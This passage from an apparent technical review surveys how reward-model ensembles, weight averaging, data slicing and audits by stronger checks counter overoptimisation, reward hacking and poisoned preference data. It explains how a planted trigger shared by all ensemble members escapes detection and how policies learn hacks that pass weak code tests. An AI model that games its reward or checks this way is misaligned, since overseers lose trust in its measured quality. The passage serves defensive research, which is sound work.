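Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles against overoptimisation in language models. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The ensembles' reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble normally had five members, trained on the same 46,000 prompts. The members differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. The researchers used two versions of the data, one with clean labels and one with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among annotators.

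With best-of-n, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models reached final gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for single models, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalised mean led to no overoptimisation in either case. Using the plain mean did lead to overoptimisation with noisy labels, as one would expect if some members overrated certain responses and averaging did not fully correct for this.

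Under PPO, taking the minimum or the penalised mean of the ensemble's scores reduced overoptimisation, but Coste and colleagues had to add a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to stop it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably. Most of the PPO comparisons used one training run per setting, so small differences between rules mean little.

Disagreement among members during PPO helps explain these results. With noisy labels, training against the mean increased the variance among members by about 2.5 times, compared with only about 20% for the penalised mean. The policy trained on the mean moved towards responses that some members scored much higher than others, a milder version of the example with one tampered member. Four members gave most of the benefit, and a fifth added little.

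Eisenstein and colleagues at Google reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They trained five versions of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in the random seed, which also determined the sample of training text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a conversation, and summarising news articles accurately.

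On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. They disagreed much more about the responses that optimisation favours. For both the Reddit and the conversation tasks, two reward models built on different pretrained versions chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time. When a reward model overrated the answer it chose, others built on the same pretrained version tended to overrate it too.

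Ensembles therefore worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. The table gives results for Reddit summaries, using ensembles that average the scores of the largest reward models. A win means a still larger T5 reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the starting policy.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five members, same pretraining, different fine-tuning | 87.3% |
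| Five members, different pretraining | 90% |

The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model, as a judge. Its judgments again favoured the ensembles over single reward models. But they showed more overoptimisation in the policies trained with reinforcement learning than the T5 model's judgments had, and no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n selection on the conversation task.

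The choice of rule for combining scores made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it. The minimum did worse overall, though it was slightly ahead with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. These results support using the mean when no member is compromised and errors are moderate, but not when one member might give a harmful reply a score of +14.

Some failures survived every ensemble because all the members rewarded them:

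- In conversations, the share of answers written as lists rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to about 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post doubled too.
- News summaries trained for accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers, since a summary that claims less contains fewer mistakes.

The preference data favoured longer summaries and copying only slightly, and did not detectably favour lists. Coste and colleagues may have seen fewer failures of this kind because their labels came from another reward model, which a smaller one can probably imitate more easily than human judgement. Random label noise is also the error that ensemble members are most likely to fit differently.

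### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble has to score every response several times. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) timed an ensemble of four reward models with 1.1 billion parameters each. Training took about four hours instead of one, and scoring a batch took 4.04 times as long as with a single model. Pretraining each member separately, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, would take far more compute.

Averaging the reward models' weights instead of their scores avoids running every model on each output. *WARM*, presented in 2024, fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained model and averages them into one. This works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually have weights close enough together that the weights in between also work. In summarisation experiments, a policy trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of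 comparisons.

*WARM* can only average reward models that share a starting point, so it cannot combine the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' best ensembles, which had different pretraining. It also doesn't keep the models' separate scores, so a developer can't take their median or see when one is far from the rest.

The tampered member's effect in the example is less clear under weight averaging. If the reward models were linear layers on the same fixed features, averaging their weights would give the mean score, and the harmful reply would win with 1.2. This doesn't hold for deeper networks. Merging has weakened planted errors in the judges that Tong and colleagues repaired and in the text classifiers in *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024).

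Other methods keep separate scores but share most of the network. Fu and Xue describe a design by Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) in which all members of the ensemble share one network except for the final layer, which produces the score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared that design with an ensemble whose members each have their own LoRA, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The LoRA ensemble was more effective against reward hacking, which fits the general finding that ensembles help more when their members differ more.

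*UMM-RM* trains a varied set of "experts" inside one reward model. It creates eight experts by copying some of the network's layers. One expert is always active, and a router switches on the other seven as needed. After training them on preference data, it merges them into a model of the original size. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary reward model, but scoring takes no longer.

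Fu and Xue compared policies trained with *UMM-RM* and with four-member ensembles, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The version with six routed experts active won 22.0% of comparisons with the mean ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The version with four active won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. During training, the score from a larger reward model still peaked and then fell, so some overoptimisation remained. The results may not carry over to more accurate reward models, because the best version ranked 57.6% of helpfulness pairs correctly and the ordinary single model only 44.6%, which is worse than guessing.

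Ensembles also did badly in a comparison by Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The existing methods they tried included four-member ensembles that used the minimum or the variance penalty, and they report that most of these methods still overoptimised. They attribute the ensembles' failures to responses unlike the training data, which several members can overrate together.

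Dai and colleagues' own method steers the policy away from such responses. Their reward model also learns to predict the next word of the responses in its training data, and the algorithm gives the lowest possible value to any word that this prediction gives almost no probability. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comsparisons involving only responses without such words, but on 58.1% of comparisons that included such words. Dai and colleagues, like Fu and Xue, compared ensembles with a method of their own, so they had less reason to tune the ensembles carefully. Still, their results and the failures that Eisenstein and colleagues found suggest that the early claim that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation was too strong.

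### Tampered members and separate data

All these experiments concern errors that nobody planted. No published experiment seems to have trained a policy against an ensemble with a deliberately tampered member, or against one whose members learned from separate slices of poisoned preference data. The closest is the test by Hahm and colleagues, in which averaging reward models with *WARM* did not remove the bias they had all learned from the same skewed preferences.

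There is little reason to expect the standard recipe to protect against poisoned data. Coste and colleagues trained all five ensemble members on the same comparisons. If a dishonest annotator had put a trigger into those comparisons, every member could have learned it. The last column of the first table shows this case, in which every rule fails. Using a different random seed for each member changes the order in which it sees the poisoned pairs, but every member still sees them.

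In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal et al. (2025) propose a theoretical method that is related to taking the minimum score across reward models, but more cautious. They construct a set of reward models that remain plausible given that some of the data may be corrupt, then choose a policy using a pessimistic estimate of its reward across the whole set. They prove guarantees under assumptions about how well the data cover the possible responses. Other methods use ensembles to filter suspicious comparisons out of the data before training. *SAFER* (2025) lists COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM among methods that filter with ensembles or simpler rules of thumb.

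Training each reward model in an ensemble on different data would limit how many of them a poisoned comparison can affect. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a method of this kind for classifiers, called Deep Partition Aggregation. It divides the training examples into slices that don't overlap, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example can change only one vote, and each changed vote cuts the winner's lead by at most two, so the result cannot change if the number of poisoned examples is less than half the lead. For example, if there are 21 slices and all the models would agree without poisoning, the lead is 21 votes and ten poisoned examples cannot change the result. If the vote without poisoning would be 11 to 10, one poisoned example can change it.

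This guarantee is hard to achieve with preference data. Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model with 212 poisoned pairs among roughly 42,500. In the worst case, each poisoned pair lands in a different slice, and keeping an honest majority then takes at least 425 slices of about 100 pairs each. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Slices of 2,000 pairs would allow only 21 members. Coste and colleagues trained every member on all the data because members trained on less perform worse.

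If the developer divides the data at random, each of the 21 slices would get about ten of the 212 poisoned pairs. Nobody seems to have tested whether ten poisoned pairs among 2,000 are enough to plant a trigger in a reward model. If they are, random slicing would spread the error to every member of the ensemble.

Dividing the data by contributor avoids that. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2022) trains one classifier on each contributor's labels and combines their predictions, so a dishonest contributor's trigger affects only one member, and the developer doesn't need to know which contributor is dishonest. *SafeNet* (2022) does the same with models from separate data owners and in some cases tolerates about 30% poisoned training data. For preference data, a developer could sort annotators into 21 groups and train a member on each. One dishonest annotator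 would corrupt at most one member, however many pairs they poisoned, and the median or a majority vote could override it.

Neither method was built for reward models. Training pushes a policy toward outputs that exploit the reward model's errors, whereas a classifier's ordinary inputs aren't selected to cause errors. The protection also depends on the contributors being separate people. An attacker with accounts in 11 of the 21 groups could control the majority, and one who had tampered with the base model would affect all 21 members without labelling anything.

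## What agreement among scorers cannot show

An ensemble does not protect against errors that all its members share, and their scores may not reveal those errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains why with fairly simple algebra, and works out how much a shared error can matter when a system picks the highest-scoring of many responses.

### Shared and individual errors

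Afrin and Shihab write each member's score for a response as

score = quality + offset + error

The offset is how lenient that member is on the prompt. It is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which response wins. The error varies between responses and consists of a shared error, which is the same for all members, and an individual error, which differs from member to member.

Suppose a reply deserves a score of 2, but its confident tone causes a shared error of +3 in all five members of an ensemble. Their individual errors are +1, −1, +0.5, −0.5 and 0, so they score it 6, 4, 5.5, 4.5 and 5. The mean is 5, because averaging cancels the individual errors but not the shared one.

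The variance of these scores, which measures how much the members disagree, is 0.5. Without the liking for a confident tone, the scores would be 3, 1, 2.5, 1.5 and 2, and their variance would also be 0.5. For J members with independent individual errors, the general formulas are

variance of the mean's error = shared variance + individual variance / J

expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1) / J

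The formula for disagreement does not include the shared variance, so the members of an ensemble can agree closely even when their mean is unreliable, as in this comparison of two five-member ensembles.

| Ensemble | Shared variance | Individual variance | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Differences between the members' offsets also add to disagreement, so a developer who hasn't put the scores on a common scale may see disagreement that isn't caused by errors.

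An early study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), found that disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble predicted their errors poorly. Gleave and Irving built the ensembles by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model on comparisons of summaries. To measure error, they had another reward model supply the labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their error was at most 0.36. In a separate test with human labels, training on the comparisons that members disagreed about most worked no better than training on random ones. Gleave and Irving suspected that members copied from one pretrained model were too similar, which fits the later finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when their members have different pretraining.

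### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the scores can find the error the scorers share, whether it measures disagreement or something more sophisticated.

Each score is the sum of quality, offset and error. The developer sees only the scores and assumes nothing about which responses are good. Any quantity that varies between responses and averages zero can be added to each response's quality and subtracted from every member's error without changing any score. What counted as shared error then counts as quality, or the reverse.

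For example, suppose every member scores a confident reply 5 and a hesitant one 2. Two different situations could produce those scores.

| Situation | Reply | Quality | Shared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members are right | Confident | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Members are right | Hesitant | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Members share a bias | Confident | 2 | +3 | 5 |
| Members share a bias | Hesitant | 5 | −3 | 2 |

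Training on these scores improves the policy if the ensemble members are right and makes it worse if they share the bias. A developer can't tell which is true from the mean, the variance, the correlations between members or anything else calculated from the scores, because the scores are the same in both cases. Adding members with the same bias would not help, since their scores would also be the same in both cases.

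A developer can learn more from the scores by making stronger assumptions. Afrin and Shihab point to CARE, a 2026 method that estimates quality from judges' scores by assuming a particular structure for how quality and shared biases affect them. The accuracy of the estimate depends on those assumptions, and the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the method has labelled the right component as quality. A developer unwilling to make such assumptions needs information from outside the ensemble.

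### Measuring quality from outside

Subtracting an outside measure of quality from each ensemble member's score gives an estimate of that member's error. The measure might come from an answer key, an expert or a scorer that isn't in the ensemble.

But the outside measure also has errors. If an expert marks a reply one point too low, every member appears to overrate it by an extra point, which looks like a shared error. A single noisy measure therefore makes the shared error look larger than it is. If the measure's errors are independent of the members' errors, they add their own variance to the apparent variance of the error in the members' mean score, while the disagreement among members stays the same.

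A second measure can correct this. Let e be the true error of the ensemble's mean, and let a and b be the errors of the two outside measures. The two estimates of e are then e − a and e − b, and their product is

(e − a)(e − b) = e² − ea − eb + ab

If all three errors are independent and average zero, the last three terms average zero over many responses, leaving the average of e², which is the variance the developer wants. Afrin and Shihab simulated 200,000 errors with a true variance of 0.625. With a noise variance of 1, a single measure gave an estimate of 1.626, and two measures gave 0.623.

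Independent measures are hard to get in practice. Suppose one of the outside measures is a language model that, like the members, gives higher scores to a confident tone. Subtracting its score removes the shared error from one of the two factors, so their product no longer detects that error, even if the other measure is perfect. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an answer key and a held-out judge.

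The rankings from two held-out reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral, had a correlation of 0.42 on school arithmetic but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts. The two-measure correction has so far worked only in simulation.

### How many independent members an ensemble is worth

With an outside measure, a developer can estimate ρ, the average correlation between the members' errors. If the errors of J members vary equally, their mean is as reliable as the mean of

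J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

members with independent errors. This effective number comes from survey sampling. At ρ = 0.6, five members count as 1.47 and a hundred count as 1.66. However many members the developer adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 1.67 in this case.

Several groups have estimated it for panels of judge models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) examined a panel of 21 judge configurations that check labels for online shopping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied panels that choose the better of two responses.

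| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open-weight models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Adding judges would probably not have helped much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on tasks from the same collection and found that the effective number of judges was 2.0 to 2.2. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including one that weighted judges by their known accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel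 and one with independent errors.

#### Judges from different families

Choosing judges from different companies reduces their correlation less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, but in Kohli's panel it was 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. The three most correlated pairs in that panel each combined models from different companies, such as Claude and Gemini.

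Whether two models make the same errors may depend more on their accuracy than on whether they share a developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Sharing a developer added about two percentage points to that rate, while a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about five. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same link between accuracy and shared errors among 130 models, even when comparing only models from different developers.

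Similarity also affects judges' scores. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade answers from 39 models and found that judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. A policy built on a model similar to its judge could therefore earn rewards for mistakes the two share.

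#### Wrong labels can inflate the correlation

These studies use labelled data as the outside measure, so errors in the labels can distort their results. When a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. This affects accurate judges most, because they make few real errors.

Wrong labels can make judges' errors look correlated even when the judges err independently. If 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently misjudges 4% of the pairs, each judge's measured accuracy would be about 92%, and the correlation between two judges' apparent errors would be about 0.46. The three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested had accuracies of 91% to 93% and a correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), so wrong labels could account for much of that correlation. They might also explain part of the link between accuracy and similarity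 of errors that Kim and colleagues report.

Hossain and colleagues tested how label noise affects the ten-judge panel. Reversing 10% of the labels at random raised the panel's correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. But those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so the test offers little reassurance about the frontier judges.

Kohli's result is harder to explain away because each label in that study is the majority view of 100 people, and the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of those people agreed.

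#### A larger effective number is not always better

The effective number also measures independence, not accuracy. Adding weak judges with unrelated errors raises it even when the panel doesn't become more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of this mixed panel was right on 91.5% of 400 general pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On 300 safety pairs, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

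### What search does to a shared error

Best-of-n selection makes shared errors worse than their average size suggests, because the highest-scoring candidate tends to have an unusually large error in its favour. Afrin and Shihab show that, with K candidates, the ensemble's mean overstates the quality of the selected response by an expected amount of at most

average offset + sqrt(2 × v × log K)

If the errors follow a bell curve, v is the variance of the error in the mean. The expected loss of quality relative to the best available candidate is at most twice the square-root term. The offset does not affect this loss because it is the same for every candidate.

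The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 16 to 256 candidates doubles the logarithm of that number, which raises the limit by a factor of the square root of two, or about 1.4. The table shows the limit on overstatement, without the offset, when each member's error has a variance of 1.

| Ensemble | 16 candidates | 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 2.35 | 3.33 |
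| Five members, correlation 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.75 |
| 100 members, correlation 0.6 | 1.83 | 2.59 |
| Five members, independent errors | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| 100 members, independent errors | 0.24 | 0.33 |

A hundred ensemble members with correlated errors choosing among 256 candidates have a higher limit than one member choosing among 16. If their errors were independent, a hundred members would almost remove the problem.

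The limit holds only under strong assumptions. The ensemble members' scores must be on a common scale, and very large errors must be no more common than under a bell curve. The candidates must also come from a known, fixed distribution. If the search adapts to earlier scores, very large errors must remain that rare after every step.

A planted error that adds 13 points to one reply in a thousand violates the bell-curve condition, and a developer who estimated v from ordinary replies would set the limit far too low. Afrin and Shihab also warn that the result doesn't cover training in which the policy keeps changing, because the policy may move towards replies where the errors behave differently. Their limit therefore applies to best-of-n selection but generally not to reinforcement learning.

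#### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab combined four reward models, built on three families of base model, and used them to choose among 32 candidates from small language models. The ensemble's effective number of members was about 1.5. Compared with a single member, it reduced overstatement by 33% for one generator and 46% for the other, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. The outside measure was another reward model, so its noise may have made the shared error look larger. The test also used only one four-member ensemble, so the gains may partly reflect which models were in it.

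A better-controlled test used an answer key for school arithmetic and tried every combination of five reward models. With 32 candidates, using all five raised the share of problems answered correctly by 2.8 percentage points over single members (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced overstatement. But the five-member mean selected a correct answer on only 10% of the 120 test problems, and on another 27% it passed over a correct candidate. None of the five alternatives to the mean, including the minimum and a variance-based penalty, was clearly better at finding correct answers. The policy solved only about 3% of its attempts, so these results may not apply to stronger policies.

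Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that doesn't need the bell-curve assumption, but with 80 pairs of candidates, its limit was no tighter than the range of the scores in all 855 settings. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

### When members agree on a planted error

Members can share a planted error too. They might all learn it from poisoned comparisons like those Rando and Tramèr used, or inherit it from the same base model. Five tampered members could then give a harmful reply identical high scores, just as five untampered members could for an excellent reply. A developer who used agreement to decide which scores to trust would accept the harmful reply. A low error correlation on ordinary test data doesn't rule this out, because the members' errors there could be nearly independent even if all of them respond to the trigger.

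Disagreement is more useful when only a minority of members are compromised, because a developer could easily notice one member scoring a harmful reply far above the other four. Even then, the average correlation across the panel can mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, this average can fall even as the panel's majority verdicts become less reliable.

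One paper recommends checking a panel against a small set of trusted examples, and one of its experiments used 100 human-labelled examples per dataset. Such a set can expose common errors that the scorers share, but it is far too small to catch a rare trigger.

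## Held-out judges and stronger checks

A developer can't tell from an ensemble's scores whether its members share an error, and needs information from outside the ensemble to find out. Researchers usually call this information "held out", but the term covers several kinds that catch different errors.

| What the developer holds out | Errors it can catch | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test data the scorer never trained on | Memorised training examples and common errors on ordinary responses | Rare triggers, and responses unlike any in the test |
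| A held-out judge, which grades the trained policy but never supplies its reward | Errors that only the training scorer makes | Errors that both scorers make |
| A strong check, such as a full test suite or an expert | Errors that many scorers share | Gaps in the check itself, or too few checks |
| A signal left out of the reward, such as the policy's written reasoning | Cheating that the final response doesn't reveal | Training that changes the signal but not the behaviour |

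Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model as a held-out judge. It exposed the proxy's errors because it scored the outputs the policy produced during training. Test data collected before training can't do this because they don't include those outputs.

### What benchmarks predict

Public benchmarks for reward models are held-out test data. The main score on RewardBench 2, for example, is accuracy, or how often a reward model ranks the right response first in a fixed test set.

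A reward model with a high benchmark score can still train a weak policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which the reward model that scored highest on the original RewardBench trained the weakest policy under PPO. It also cites a finding by the RewardBench 2 developers that high scores may not carry over to PPO when the reward model and the policy come from different model lineages.

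Part of the problem is that accuracy depends only on rankings. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but affects training as much as halving β, the strength of the KL penalty.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' accuracy with the quality of the policies they were used to train. The study used two small judges to train two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and the judge marked each item true or false, or rated it from 0 to 10. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the finished policies.

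Ratings trained a better policy than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. The result was clearest with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, whose ratings trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Yet in all four settings tested, its ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than its verdicts did.

Tied scores probably explain much of this. True-or-false verdicts often give several responses in a group the same total, so GRPO can't favour the better ones. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. Training can therefore work better with a slightly less accurate judge that separates most responses than with a more accurate one that leaves them tied.

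A judge's accuracy and its usefulness for training sometimes go together. When Zhang and colleagues had the judge give its verdict before its written critique, this order was the most accurate option in five of eight settings and trained the best policy in 12 of 16. One weakness of the study is that GPT-OSS-120B belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B and also helped produce the reference labels, so any preference the two models share would count as an improvement in the policy.

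### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Developers often respond to a known bias in a reward model by subtracting its effect from the score. If the model favours long answers, for example, they estimate how many points it gives for extra length and take those points off. The policy may then exploit something else that the reward model favours. Lamparth and colleagues call this shift reward bias substitution.

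The demonstration used a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained with GRPO against a public reward model. A length penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, and each setting was run four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |

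The penalty shortened the responses as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but the policy's stated confidence became a less reliable indicator of whether an answer was right. A developer who checked only length and accuracy would have called the correction a success.

Accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels in the runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less clear whether optimizing for confidence lowered accuracy. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and a policy under pressure to write less may do less work before it answers.

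#### Why a fixed test can't tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a test on a fixed set of responses can give the same result whether a correction helps or harms. The theorem assumes that training reaches the best policy under the KL penalty. Only the starting model varies, while β, the reward model, the correction, the test responses and the definition of true quality stay fixed. There are four starting models for which every possible test score is identical but the trained policies turn out differently. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every response.

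A small example shows how. Suppose a reward model computes

score = accuracy + length + confidence

and only accuracy matters. The developer subtracts length from the score. Assume that β is 1 and that the three features follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 among the starting model's responses. Rewarding length then also shifts every feature that goes along with length, by an amount equal to their correlation. Removing the reward undoes the shift:

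change in accuracy = −(correlation of length with accuracy)

change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence)

| Starting model | Length and accuracy | Length and confidence | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| B | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| C | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| D | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

The correction succeeds with model A. With B, it improves accuracy but also makes the policy more confident. With C, it lowers accuracy and makes the policy more confident. With D, it lowers accuracy, because long answers were better, and leaves confidence unchanged. The corrected reward model gets the same score in all four cases on a benchmark of other models' responses, because the benchmark doesn't depend on the starting model.

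The theorem proves that such starting models exist, but not how often a real correction ends up like C or D. It also doesn't address what a developer could learn by testing on the starting model's own responses, which would show different correlations in each row.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can distinguish the outcomes by comparing a policy optimised against the original reward model with one optimised against the corrected one. The developer has to measure true quality and every other suspected bias in both policies. Best-of-n selection or a short training run is enough for the comparison. They recommend trying at least two unrelated starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the truth). The comparison can rule out substitution only among the biases the developer measures.

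A survey of 30 published corrections found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. In 12 of the studies, quality improved after optimisation, but the researchers didn't report the side effects they needed to. Another 13 didn't measure the change in true quality.

One of these corrections, which adjusts scores for length, also failed when answers to the same prompt were compared. Across all responses to a set of general prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and there four recent reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than before.

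### Where to spend strong checks

A strong check can catch an error that every scorer shares, but running one on every response usually takes too many resources. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how to use a limited number of strong checks during GRPO. A weak check that needs fewer resources grades every response, and a strong check examines some of the responses it accepts. They call a response a hack if it passes the weak check but fails the strong one. Their weak check runs tests on computer code, but the same arithmetic applies to a judge model that accepts or rejects responses.

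#### What reward to give a caught hack

The obvious choice is to give a caught hack the same reward as an ordinary failure. That turns out to be too lenient.

Take a group of 16 responses with four hacks and twelve failures, where passing the weak check earns 3.5 and failing it earns 0.5. The group's mean is

(4 × 3.5 + 12 × 0.5) / 16 = 1.25

and its standard deviation is 1.34. Without any strong checks, each hack has an advantage of (3.5 − 1.25) / 1.34 = 1.68 and each failure has −0.56, so training makes the hacks more likely.

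Suppose the strong check catches all four hacks. If their reward drops to 0.5, all 16 responses have the same reward and every advantage is zero. The push towards hacking is gone, but nothing pushes against it. If their reward drops to −2.5, the mean becomes −0.25 and the advantages change sign:

| Reward for a caught hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not corrected) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
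| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

The general rule is to set the reward as far below the reward for a failure as the reward for a pass is above it, which here gives 0.5 − (3.5 − 0.5) = −2.5. In this group, any reward below 0.5 would give nearly the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The exact value matters more when the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or when the group also contains correct answers. The correction also makes the twelve ordinary failures more likely, which is a drawback of having no correct answer in the group to reinforce.

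#### Which responses to check

Hacks gain most in groups where the weak check accepts few responses. If it accepts only one response in a group of 16, that response has an advantage of 3.75, and one stronger check is enough to reverse it if the response is a hack. If the weak check accepts twelve, each has an advantage of only 0.56, and reversing them all would take twelve stronger checks.

Li and colleagues therefore check whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest accepted responses, until they have checked a set share of all accepted responses. They prove that this leaves the least total advantage on hacks among plans that check whole groups, choose them only by the number accepted, and give every caught hack the same reward. The proof assumes that a check is no more useful in a group with more accepted responses. This assumption could fail if most hacks were in groups where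 nearly every response is accepted.

#### What happened in training

The plan was tested on programming problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. At the start, 24% of the model's responses to the training problems were hacks. Training ran for 40 steps, with enough strong checks to cover a third of the accepted responses. Hacks that were caught received a reward of −2.5.

| Accepted responses checked | Hack rate in the last ten steps |
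|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single responses at random | 46% to 56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36% to 52% |
| Whole groups, fewest accepted first | Near zero |

The successful plan used 53% as many strong checks as the plan that checked random groups, because the number of accepted responses fell as the hacks disappeared. Across three runs, 0.1% to 0.3% of its responses to new problems were hacks, compared with 49% to 62% for the plan that checked random groups.

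Selection and correction were both necessary. When Li and colleagues checked the eight groups with the fewest acceptances at each step, the hack rate ended at 46% if caught hacks received a reward of 0.5 and at 0.04% if they received −2.5. Checking every accepted response while giving caught hacks 0.5 was unreliable, with three runs ending at hack rates of 1%, 8% and 21%.

The plan worked in both runs that checked 20% of accepted responses, but with 10% checked, the hack rate ended at 40% and 45%. Developers may be able to predict whether a plan will work before training by adding up the advantages hacks would receive under it in a sample of about 1,000 prompts. Hacking should fade if the total is negative and persist if it is positive. This prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs. The size of the total was less useful, because one plan with a more negative total did worse in training.

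Suppressing hacks didn't make the model detectably better at programming. In a second environment, where a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on arithmetic puzzles, the model solved 5 percentage points more of the new problems with the plan than with checks on random groups, though this result comes from only one run.

A standard statistical method, also tested on the puzzles, checks responses at random and enlarges the penalty so that it is right on average. With 28% of accepted responses checked, a caught hack gets −5.94 instead of −0.8. This also suppressed hacking, but the policies' solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower. Checking every accepted response did about as well as the selective plan, which used 28% as many checks, so the loss seems to come from noise from a few very large penalties.

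#### If the strong check is wrong

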